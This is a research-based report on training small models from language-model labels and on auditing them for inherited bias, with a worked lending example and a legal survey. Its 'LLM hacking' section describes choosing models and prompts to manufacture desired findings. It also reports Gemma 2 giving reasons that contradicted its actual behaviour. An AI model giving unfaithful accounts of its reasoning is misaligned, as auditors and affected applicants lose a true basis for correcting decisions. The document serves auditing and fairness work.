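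*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four collections of text, using labels from BERT and three language models. The researchers fitted logistic regressions with four inputs and measured how far the estimated weights were from those they would have got with expert labels for every text. On average, both methods came closer to those weights than a small set of expert labels did alone. Design-based supervised learning usually did best, but on a collection about misinformation it did worse than the expert labels alone, and the researchers could not explain why.

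Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. But *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) reports that with only 25 human labels, the ranges produced by design-based supervised learning contained the true value more than 86% of the time on all 17 tasks. Those tasks, though, involved estimating a single share, which takes less data than estimating five numbers at once.

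### How the choice of model and prompt changes a conclusion

An organisation that compares groups using uncorrected machine labels may reach a different conclusion with a different model or prompt. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in social science. They had 18 language models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published studies, with several prompts for each task, and collected 13 million labels.

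One study used labels from language models to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two sets of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. It compared each conclusion with the one from human labels. The machine labels led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest. Missing a real difference was usually more common than finding a false one.

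The researchers call these errors *LLM hacking*, although most can happen without bad intent. Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by trying different models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. For 68.3% of those where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination reversed it.

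Some of the wrong conclusions are less serious than they sound, because a trivial change in the labels can move a result from just inside the usual limit for significance to just outside it. Error rates came close to 70% near that limit, but errors were also common far from it. Even a task with a weighted F1 score of 93% led to wrong conclusions half the time. No model tested was newer than GPT-4o and Qwen3, so current ones may do better.

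A team checking for group bias may try several prompts and keep the one whose machine labels show the smallest gap between groups. That prompt may be fairer, or its errors may happen to hide the gap. The team should therefore record every prompt it tries and confirm the chosen prompt's gap on human labels that it did not use to make the choice.

Baumann and colleagues also compared 21 ways of using human labels to reduce these errors. With only 100 human labels, about 10% of the hypotheses without a real difference produced a false finding. Adding uncorrected machine labels raised that to 30–40%. Design-based supervised learning greatly reduced false findings, as did a related method that has people label the cases where the labelling model is most likely to be wrong. But these methods missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than uncorrected labels did.

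Baumann and colleagues found an overall error rate of about 20% with 1,000 human labels and no machine labels, lower on average than with any method that used machine labels. This seems to contradict Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues, who found that corrected machine labels usually beat a small set of expert labels. But the two studies used different texts and different measures. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how close an estimate came to the reference value, while Baumann and colleagues counted whether it led to the same yes-or-no conclusion.

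Once an organisation has a thousand or more human labels, it can also train the small model on them directly. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao propose this in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023), with a separate small model for each category. They also tested having a language model reword the training texts to add variety, while people still supplied the labels. A few thousand human labels can match a far larger set of machine labels, as they did in Horych and colleagues' experiment. An organisation should therefore compare the two before paying for a large labelling run, using human-labelled cases kept out of both training sets.

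## Auditing the small model

A small model is easier to examine than the language model that labelled its training data. An auditor can find out what the small model does, which people its mistakes affect and which labels led to those mistakes, but not why the language model chose those labels.

### What becomes easier, and what stays hidden

A small model always gives the same answer to the same input, so a second auditor can repeat a test exactly. It also takes so little compute that an auditor can run it on every past case and on thousands of altered copies. AlMarri and colleagues, who compared boosted trees with three language models on LendingClub loans, had to limit this kind of testing on the language models. They used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs by measuring how it changes when different combinations of inputs are replaced. Each loan took about 440 calls to the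 language model, so explaining 250 loans took about 110,000. A logistic regression can compute that many scores on a laptop in about a second.

Some small models are also readable, such as a logistic regression with few inputs or a decision tree that fits on a page. But the numbers inside a compact text encoder mean nothing individually, and a boosted model may contain hundreds of trees. Even a logistic regression on word counts can have ten thousand weights, too many for anyone to take in at once.

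A readable weight does not explain why the labelling model chose its labels. If a lender's model has a large negative weight on the word "agency", the labelling model probably rejected many applications that contained it. It may have misread the lender's rule, relied on a stereotype about temporary workers or reacted to other words in the same applications, but a yes-or-no label does not record the reason.

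Asking the labelling model for its reasons afterwards is unreliable. Gemma 2, one of three small language models from 2024 that AlMarri and colleagues tested, answered that a high ratio of debt to income makes repayment less likely, but according to SHAP, high ratios pushed its predictions towards repayment. Newer models may explain their predictions more accurately, but an auditor would have to check that.

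### Error rates by group

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a lender's policy requires two years of steady income. A language model labelled each of 40,000 past applications as meeting the rule or not. A logistic regression then learned to predict those labels from the applicants' own descriptions of their work and a few figures from their bank statements. An applicant passes if the regression's score is at least 0.5.

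The audit begins with human-labelled cases held out of training. Groups A and B each include 400 people whom reviewers judged to be steady earners. The small model wrongly fails 32 of them (8%) in group A and 72 (18%) in group B. The margin of error on this 10-point gap is about 4.6 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Groups may differ in how many people meet the rule, so comparing their approval rates, though simpler, can mislead. Coots and colleagues make this objection to the usual audits of online lenders, which compare approval rates or interest rates between groups. Their own audit also showed that an auditor needs to know people's race and sex even when the model must not use them. Adding both as inputs would have corrected the model's errors about women and Black borrowers, but American lending law forbids using them.

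Testing a small model against the labelling model's own labels would hide any improvement on the labelling model. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the labels of Llama Guard 3, which flags unsafe requests to chatbots. The public benchmarks they used for testing contained no harmless requests, so they set aside 600, many of which looked superficially like violations. Their smallest text-generating model wrongly flagged 3.8% of these, compared with 4.8% for Llama Guard. The difference is only about six requests and could be chance, but a test against Llama Guard's own labels could not have shown it.

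### Finding the proxies

Next the auditor checks whether the small model's inputs reveal an applicant's group. A quick way is to train a throwaway model to predict the group from those inputs. If the throwaway model does little better than guessing, the inputs probably contain no strong proxy for the group. If it predicts well, the small model could treat the groups differently, and the auditor has to find out whether it does.

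With a logistic regression, simple arithmetic shows how much each input adds to the difference between groups:

contribution of an input = weight × (group B's average − group A's average)

The contributions add up to the difference between the groups' average scores before the formula converts them to values between 0 and 1. The auditor should calculate this only for people whom reviewers judged to be steady earners, so that real differences between the groups in meeting the rule do not affect the result.

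| Input | Weight | Group A's average | Group B's average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions "agency" | −1.20 | 0.05 | 0.35 | −0.36 |
| Mentions "salary" | +0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| Months with a deposit, out of 24 | +0.15 | 23.0 | 22.8 | −0.03 |
| All other inputs | | | | −0.02 |
| Total | | | | −0.50 |

The word "agency" accounts for 72% of the difference. Counting the mistakes separately for people who do and do not use the word confirms its role:

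| Steady earners wrongly failed | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mention "agency" | 8 of 20 (40%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Do not mention it | 24 of 380 (6%) | 16 of 260 (6%) |

The groups pass at the same rate within each row. An auditor who compared only applicants with similar jobs would report no bias, even though group B's steady earners fail more than twice as often overall. That gap is acceptable only if agency work is a good reason to fail someone. The lender's rule does not mention agency work, and reviewers found that all of these people had steady incomes.

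Boosted trees and text encoders have no single weight per input to multiply. The auditor can instead replace one input with values from other applicants chosen at random, score everyone again and measure how much the gap between groups changes.

### Paired cases

A paired-profile test that swaps names would show no difference, because this model never receives a name, and the result might reassure people who did not know that. The auditor has to change inputs the model does receive, for example by replacing "paid through an agency" with "paid by my employer" while keeping the deposits the same.

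In a logistic regression, the auditor can calculate a clue's effect from its weight. A weight of −1.2 multiplies the odds of passing by about 0.30, so an applicant who would have scored 0.70 scores 0.41 and fails. With trees or an encoder, the auditor has to run the model on each pair, and should also try changing several clues together, because these models can respond to combinations.

The labelling model should judge the same pairs. If it also fails more of the copies that mention an agency, the small model probably inherited the problem. If only the small model does, the problem arose in training, and more accurate labels might not fix it. Training seems to have been the source when Weng and colleagues' BERT encoder misread radiologists' shorthand that GPT-5.3 had understood.

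### Reasons for one applicant

The auditor can use the same arithmetic to find the reasons for an individual refusal. The auditor subtracts a reference applicant's inputs from the refused applicant's, multiplies each difference by the model's weight for that input and lists the most negative results. For many applicants in group B, the first item would be "your application mentions agency work".

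That sentence describes the calculation correctly, but no clause of the lender's policy supports it. Drafting reasons for a sample of refusals is therefore a useful test, even where applicants have no legal right to reasons. If staff cannot match the main reason for a refusal to a clause, they should suspect either the model or the policy.

When nobody can read a model, the reasons for its decisions come from an approximation such as SHAP, which needs checking. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose adding up the effects that an explanation assigns to each input and measuring how well the total reproduces the model's predictions on new cases. Across 13 real datasets, the best explanation method depended on how strongly the inputs were related, and SHAP did best on those with related inputs. Some common quality measures rated a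 deliberately damaged explanation above the intact one. Selbæk and Hammer's test covers only explanations that treat each input separately, so an explanation can score low because the model relies on combinations of inputs.

Related inputs can also make an accurate calculation misleading. In the boosted trees that AlMarri and colleagues trained on repayment records, higher interest rates raised the predicted chance of repayment, according to SHAP, but they lowered it in all three language models. The trees' result looks backwards, possibly because the lender's risk grade and the interest rate carry much of the same information, so the grade may already account for most of the effect of risk. A letter telling an applicant that their low interest rate counted against them would make little sense.

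### From a weight back to the labels

The last step is to trace the suspect weight to particular labels. If an input records only whether a word is present, and training puts no penalty on large weights, a fitted logistic regression's average score on the training cases containing the word equals the share of those cases labelled "yes". An auditor can therefore start by checking the labels on those cases.

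Suppose 2,000 of the lender's training applications mention an agency, and the labelling model passed 900 of them. Reviewers read a random 200 of the 1,100 it failed and find that 120 met the rule. In most of the 120, the labelling model had treated the end of each short contract as a break in income, although wages arrived every month. Staff add a sentence about consecutive contracts to the prompt, relabel all 2,000 applications and retrain the small model. If the weight on "agency" shrinks from −1.2 to nearly zero, they have found the cause. If it barely moves, other inputs that often appear with the word are probably involved. Either way, the retrained model needs to be tested on a fresh human-labelled sample.

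Builders can make this search easier by recording which labels led to each rule from the start. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) describes a decision tree that grows from a language model's answers. When a new answer agrees with an existing rule, the rule gains support. When it disagrees, the system splits the rule at the first feature on which the two cases differ. The system relies on a rule only after the language model has confirmed it in more than one episode. A similar tally for the lender would show which labels supported each rule. But the tally would count agreement with the language model, so a consistent mistake about agency workers would also have strong support.

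With boosted trees or an encoder, many training cases influence each score, so the auditor cannot trace a score back to particular cases as directly. The auditor can instead relabel or remove a suspect set of cases, retrain the model and compare the results, which is practical because the model is small.

### Searching for a fairer model of equal accuracy

Because training is cheap, the lender can also look for a *less discriminatory alternative*, a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap between groups. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that one almost certainly exists. Unless a model is already as accurate as possible, others can reach about the same accuracy while making different mistakes, and some will spread their mistakes more evenly across groups. The lender can usually narrow the first model's gap with some effort, though finding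 the model with the smallest possible gap is difficult.

The lender could train 200 versions with different inputs, settings and random starting points, discard those that are clearly less accurate, and pick the one with the smallest gap among the rest. It has to measure both accuracy and the gap on human labels. If it used the language model's labels, it might discard a version that no longer wrongly fails steady agency workers, because that version would disagree with those labels. The lender also needs to confirm the chosen version's gap on cases kept out of the search, as it does when choosing among prompts.

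Someone must decide which gap to reduce. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) uses the difference in how often a model selects people from each group. If more people in one group actually meet the rule, closing that gap means accepting more errors in at least one group, whereas closing the gap in wrongful refusals would leave a difference in approvals. The search is also limited here because all 200 versions learn from the same labels. Dropping the word "agency" as an input may help, but relabelling the 2,000 applications deals with the cause.

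### The argument for readable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for choosing a readable model from the outset. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes the common assumption that readable models are less accurate. She writes that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on carefully prepared tables with meaningful columns. When her team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped more than the choice of method, because it exposed data errors that the team could then fix.

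Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. Rudin says a model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. Using more factors also creates more chances for typing errors. If 1% of entries contain an error, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one.

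Rudin also objects to explaining an unreadable model with a second, simpler one. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong for a tenth of the people who receive it, and even one that always matches can give the wrong reasons. Because race is correlated with age and criminal record in the data, an explanation based on race could predict the output of a program that never used race. A study cited in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) found a similar problem in credit scoring. Two models made identical predictions on every case, so tests of their outputs on those cases could not have told them apart. Yet gender influenced one, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history.

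Selbæk and Hammer's method partly answers Rudin's objection about faithfulness, because it lets an organisation measure how much of a model's behaviour an explanation captures before relying on it. But an explanation can score well overall and still be wrong about a particular applicant.

Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for tabular data and weaker for posts or clinical notes, where meaning depends on word order. Even for text, a readable model is worth trying first. In the police-records project, a logistic regression was competitive with more complex models, and its largest weights made sense to its builders. But readability does not improve the labels. Qiu and colleagues, who build trees from rules proposed by a language model, warn that the trees inherit any bias in that model, and they leave auditing to future work.

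### Whether people catch more mistakes

A readable model might help the loan officers and moderators who check individual decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether readability helps people use a model, in four experiments with 3,800 participants. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, along with its predictions, and others saw only the same predictions.

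People who could see the weights of a two-weight model were better at predicting its output than people who could not, but they did not follow it more closely when it was right. When the model greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, the people who could see the weights corrected the price less. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result.

The difference vanished in the third experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. In the fourth, it returned for people who received no warning and essentially disappeared for those who saw a message about the odd mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. A lender could ask staff for their own judgment before showing them the score, and could flag unusual applications.

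The researchers themselves had seen from the model's readable weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed an apartment to exploit this flaw. Transparency can therefore help an auditor looking for weaknesses, even if it hinders someone working through a queue of cases.

Later experiments have found at most modest benefits. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people forecasting demand for rental bikes had an average error of 108.75 with a transparent model and 115.90 with an opaque one, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) reports preliminary results from 42 people who studied plots of a model's behaviour. They improved on its predictions but identified its weak regions only about a third of the time, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

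The study closest to the lender's problem is *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* by Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023). They built logistic regressions that were deliberately biased against women and had 350 people review the predictions for small loans. One model used the applicant's gender, and another used the applicant's university, a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each input had contributed to the prediction.

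People were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when the chart showed gender, but not when it showed the university. In both cases, people who saw the chart approved fewer women than people who did not, perhaps because it made the model's verdicts easier to justify. For the university model, people's decisions became fairer only when they had the chart and were also warned about the bias. Telling people about the bias and naming the women's colleges, without a chart, made them see the unfairness but did not change their decisions. The participants were members of the public recruited online, so trained loan officers might do better.

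Even experts can miss a model's bias when they are given explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased AI with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. That figure combines the effects of the bias and the explanations, so it does not show that the explanations caused the harm. Still, an organisation should not rely on its staff to notice a proxy from a list of weights, so the auditor has to find it and tell them.

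### Associations that do not reach the labels

An audit of outputs can also miss something inside the labelling model. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of applications with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names, and gave different answers for only 22 pairs. Because so few answers differed, the test would probably have detected a gap of about 0.9 percentage points or more.

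The researchers then compared the numbers inside the model as it processed the two versions. The average difference grew through most of the layers and almost vanished in the last one. They multiplied this difference by up to 40 and added it to the model's internal numbers for 32 approved applications with white names. Nearly all became refusals, provided the difference was added in certain middle layers. Differences between names of the same race had much less effect. In another model, Qwen2.5, approvals for applicants with Black names were the easiest to reverse, and a third model gave no reliable result.

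A push many times larger than the natural difference reveals little about ordinary decisions. The comparison with same-race names is also weaker than it looks, because those differences were already smaller. But the researchers also found that certain prompts could produce a racial gap in the decisions without mentioning race, so the hidden association can matter in practice.

A small model that learns only from outputs has no access to these internal numbers. If the labels do not differ by race, it has no racial difference to copy. Soft labels would probably have been safe here too, since Gemma's confidence did not differ noticeably between the groups. This protection applies only to the prompt tested. It may also fail if a builder feeds the labelling model's internal numbers into the small model, because they could carry the racial signal.

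Compact text encoders need an audit even when the labels are clean, because they retain associations from earlier training. *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) found that smaller language models trained on a larger one's written reasoning reverted to biased associations with crime that larger models had learned to suppress. The smaller models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and generated text, so an encoder that outputs only a yes or no might behave differently.

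The case for ruling out subliminal learning in encoders has also weakened. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that a hidden trait can pass between models that differ in their starting weights, training text, size and architecture, though the models in those experiments passed on far more information than one verdict per case. The practical safeguards for an encoder are the paired cases and the error rates by group.

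### Labelling the steps as well as the verdict

A builder can preserve some of the reasons behind a verdict by also asking the labelling model separate questions. For the steady-income rule, these could include "Did wages arrive in at least 22 of the last 24 months?" and "Was there a gap of more than 60 days?". The answers are called *concept labels*. The small model learns to predict them, and a short formula written by the policy staff turns its predictions into a decision. The mistake about agency contracts would probably have appeared as wrong answers to the question about gaps, which a reviewer could have checked against the bank statement.

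Yu and Zhao built a more automated version for text. The language model proposes yes-or-no concepts and the links between them, then marks whether each concept applies to each training case. The small model has a separate predictor for each concept. For a restaurant review, one predictor judges the food, another judges the service, and a third combines the two into an overall impression. A final predictor then chooses the label. The method beat both a plain network and a model with unlinked concepts on all eight text benchmarks. An engineer can see which predictor went wrong and retrain only that one.

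An auditor should be cautious about this design because every predictor, including the one that makes the final decision, also reads the text. The decision can therefore depend on something none of the concepts covers, such as dialect. A formula that uses only the concept answers keeps the final decision from using the text directly, though it may be less accurate. The language model also generates the concepts, with no human involvement. For decisions about people, questions taken from the written policy are easier to defend.

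Concept labels take more work to review, because reviewers must check the answer to every question as well as the verdict. A proxy can still distort an answer, and the answers do not prove how the labelling model reached its original verdict. They are useful because they replace that verdict with steps that people can verify.

Experts seem able to learn from such models. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts could change a model's concept answers and see how its prediction changed. They made fewer changes as they became familiar with the model, perhaps because they had come to understand it. But they also reported giving its predictions little weight, and they had to probe it repeatedly to learn how sensitive it was to each concept. An auditor with a week to spend on a model could reasonably do this, but it would probably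 take too long for a loan officer with applicants waiting.

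## Who is answerable for the inherited judgments

An audit can trace a refusal to a mistaken label, but it can't settle who owes the applicant an answer. Suppose a warehouse worker in group B applies to the lender in the previous example. An employment agency has paid her every month for three years through a series of short contracts, so she meets the rule of two years' steady income. But the small model penalises the word "agency", because the labelling model treated gaps between such contracts as breaks in income. Her application fails because of that word, and a loan officer sends the refusal.

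At least five parties contributed, though some of them may work for the same company:

| Party | What it could have known | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the labelling model | How the model tends to handle vague rules, but not this lender's policy or this applicant | The model and its documentation |
| Writer of the prompt | That the policy does not explain how to treat consecutive contracts | The prompt, by adding a sentence |
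| Builder of the small model | That 120 of 200 failed agency applications met the rule, if someone had read them | The labels, the inputs and the training |
| Lender | That steady earners in group B fail more than twice as often as those in group A | The testing budget, the threshold, the appeals process and whether to use the model at all |
| Loan officer | That this applicant's wages arrived every month, given time to read her bank statements | This one decision, if the lender allows overrides |

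The officer who handled the applicant's file could have corrected only that one decision, while the people who could have prevented thousands of such refusals never saw her.

### Lending law in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. Most of the duties fall on the *creditor*, which the regulation (*12 CFR Part 1002*) defines as anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions in the ordinary course of business. Under the CFPB's official commentary (*Comment for 1002.2*), this can include an investor that influences a decision by indicating whether it will buy the loan.

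The lender is clearly a creditor. A separate company that runs the small model on each application might be one too, since the model's score influences the decision. The provider of the labelling model probably isn't, because its model labelled only past applications.

Even a creditor is liable for another creditor's violation only if it knew or had reasonable notice of the practice before becoming involved. A builder whose tests had revealed the problem with agency workers would therefore be more exposed to liability than one that had run no tests, although a court could still find that the builder without tests had reasonable notice.

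Whether the refusal counts as discrimination depends on which of two legal theories applies. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. *Disparate impact* means applying a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without a sufficient business reason. If groups A and B differ by race, the worker's complaint is about disparate impact, because the small model never received her race but penalised a word that is more common in her group.

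Regulation B recognised disparate-impact claims until July 21, 2026. The CFPB proposed removing them in November 2025 and adopted the proposal unchanged in April 2026, despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The CFPB now holds that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not accept that reading.

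On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for the National Consumer Law Center, which helps represent them, describes their case. It is the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

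Federal agencies are unlikely to bring such a claim for the worker, because an April 2025 executive order made disparate-impact enforcement a low priority for them (cited in Chang 2026, *Stanford Law Review Online*).

Other laws may still help her. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and the CFPB's rule does not change that Act, which covers mortgages. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, but mortgage lenders have asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes them towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A lender working in several states therefore can't treat the federal change as permission to stop measuring gaps between groups.

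A different labelling error could still amount to disparate treatment. Suppose the prompt had included applicants' names and the language model had failed applicants with typically Black names more often. Regulation B forbids creditors to consider race in any aspect of a credit transaction, including standards of creditworthiness. But the lender did not intend the disparity, and the small model was never given names. The regulation does not mention training labels, so it's unclear how a court would classify the case.

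The worker may have a simpler argument if her agency job is part-time. A lender is not allowed to discount income because it comes from part-time work, but it may consider how likely the income is to continue. She could point out that the labelling model did not assess that likelihood and misread her kind of contract.

### The reasons a lender must give

The worker has a right to reasons even if nobody discriminated against her. The lender must notify her within 30 days of receiving her completed application and either give specific reasons or tell her how to request them. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires those reasons to describe the factors the lender actually scored. The lender may not omit a main reason, even if its connection to creditworthiness is unclear.

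One accepted method is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. For the worker, "agency employment" would probably come first.

These rules do not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her, or to mention that a language model supplied the labels. She would learn that agency work hurt her application, but not that the cause was a misreading of the lender's policy. A lender that uses a compact text encoder has a harder task, because it must name the factors accurately without being able to read the model.

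Regulation B also treats a model trained on opinions differently from one trained on repayment. A lender may use age as a predictor in a scoring system built by comparing creditworthy applicants with non-creditworthy ones, provided the system does not penalise people aged 62 or older. A model trained on a language model's verdicts was not built from such a comparison, so it probably counts as a *judgmental system*, in which a lender may consider age only to assess a specific element of creditworthiness. A lender that buys a scoring system is responsible for validating it on its own data once it has enough.

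Bank supervisors also issue guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance in April 2026. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new version covers testing, monitoring and products bought from vendors. But it is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for not following it.

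The guidance excludes generative AI but still covers other AI models, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out. So it excludes the labelling model but probably covers the small model. A careful validator would still have to check the labels, because a model that has learned the wrong rule is not conceptually sound.

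### A settlement about copied judgments

The closest legal precedent for training a lending model on questionable judgments involves human judgments. In July 2025 the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that included training models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions", according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025).

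According to the settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard. People chose its inputs and weights based on what they expected to predict default. Until 2018, staff could also override the model's recommendations, with no written policy on when to do so. For example, they might give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

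Earnest later introduced a model for new student loans. The state alleged that Earnest had designed it, at least in part, to replicate the earlier refinancing decisions, and had never tested its models for disparate impact. One of the refinancing model's inputs was the average default rate at the applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

The refusal letters also had problems. Staff chose reasons from a menu that sometimes left out the educational inputs the models used, and in those cases they picked another reason. When software failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the model had refused someone without being able to see how it reached that result.

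Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. The state alleged that the company had copied unreliable decisions without checking them, a complaint that did not depend on whether people or software had made those decisions. A lender that trained on unchecked language-model labels would be open to the same complaint. The state also relied on its own law against unfair business practices, so that part of its argument doesn't depend on the CFPB's interpretation of federal law.

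The remedies require the lender, Earnest, to list the data used to train each model, test its models for unfair lending every year, use methods that keep its models interpretable and be able to check every reason it gives an applicant. Earnest may hire outsiders to review its compliance, but it remains fully responsible.

### European rules on scores and explanations

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or triage emergency patients as high-risk. Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, which here means whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. A lender that builds its own small model is therefore both the provider and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for these uses to December 2, 2027.

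Once they apply, the provider must have suitable procedures for managing its training data, explicitly including labeling, and must examine the data for likely biases. These requirements cover the mistake in the worker's case more directly than anything in Regulation B. The Act also has rules for companies that make general-purpose language models, but they largely concern the models themselves and the products that contain them. A small model trained on a language model's labels does not contain the language model, so these rules may not help its builder much.

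It is less clear whether a logistic regression falls under the Act. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission listed linear and logistic regression among established methods that can fall outside the definition of an AI system. But the same guidelines describe learning from labelled examples as a typical AI technique, and the lender's model fits both descriptions. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union will ultimately decide. A builder who chose logistic regression to avoid the Act would take a considerable legal risk.

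Whatever kind of model a lender uses, EU data-protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect a person. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that calculates scores but does not approve or refuse loans. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A company that sells scores therefore can't avoid responsibility just because its customer sends the refusal. This reasoning would apply to a separate builder that scored the warehouse worker, but probably not to the provider of the labelling model, which never processed her application.

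In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile-phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet Austria assessed her credit. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must give them to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

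In Europe, the lender might therefore have to tell the worker that she would have passed if her application hadn't mentioned an agency. An American lender could just give "agency employment" as the reason. Neither answer would necessarily reveal the labelling mistake, but the European one would make it much easier to suspect.

### Hospitals and online platforms

American hospitals that receive federal money must not discriminate through software that supports decisions about patients. A 2024 federal rule also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. Inherited bias can fall outside this second duty. If a labelling model rated women's symptoms as less urgent, a small model with no input for sex could learn to do the same from the wording of patients' notes. The ban on discrimination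 would still apply, but the hospital would have less reason to look for the problem.

Developers of clinical software can also face American medical-device law. Congress exempted some software that advises doctors, on the condition that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A triage model would have difficulty meeting that condition if its training labels gave only urgency levels, without reasons.

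The EU's Digital Services Act puts the duties for content moderation on the platform. The platform must usually tell users why it removed a post and whether it used automated tools. Larger platforms must let users appeal, and may not decide those appeals by automated means alone. They must also publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rates. Error rates measured against the labelling model's labels would leave out the errors a small model inherited from it. In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 law, shields platforms from most lawsuits over removing posts, so the platform's appeals process is often a user's only practical remedy.

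### What the providers' terms allow

A builder needs permission to train on the labels before any of these laws matters. In their 2025 terms for businesses, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google barred customers from using their services to develop competing models. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 made an exception for models that classify data, as long as the customer did not distribute or sell them to others.

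A credit model for the lender's own use would fit that exception. A vendor that sold the same model to 50 lenders would have to argue that it did not compete with OpenAI. That argument is plausible for credit scoring but harder to make for content moderation, since OpenAI offers its own moderation service. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 allowed training on the model's outputs, but the name of any resulting model that a builder distributed had to begin with "Llama".

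A second set of terms covers high-stakes uses. OpenAI's October 2025 policy barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including credit and medicine. Anthropic's policy required a qualified professional to review certain decisions, including loan approvals, before they became final. Google had a similar restriction.

These policies were written for language models that take part in decisions, so it is unclear how they apply to distillation. The lender's language model labelled old applications, and a different program refused the warehouse worker. Read literally, the policies might not cover her refusal, but their purpose suggests that they should. A lender could ask its provider to confirm in writing whether they apply, and should do so under its current contract because providers often revise their terms.

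The terms also determine who pays when a label is wrong. Providers generally promise little about accuracy and often limit their liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A lender that paid one cent per case to label 40,000 applications, and bought nothing else, might recover no more than $400, even if the mistake led to thousands of refusals. Providers protect many business customers against copyright claims, but not against discrimination claims. Unless the lender negotiates better terms, it carries nearly all the financial risk.

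### Can a vendor be liable?

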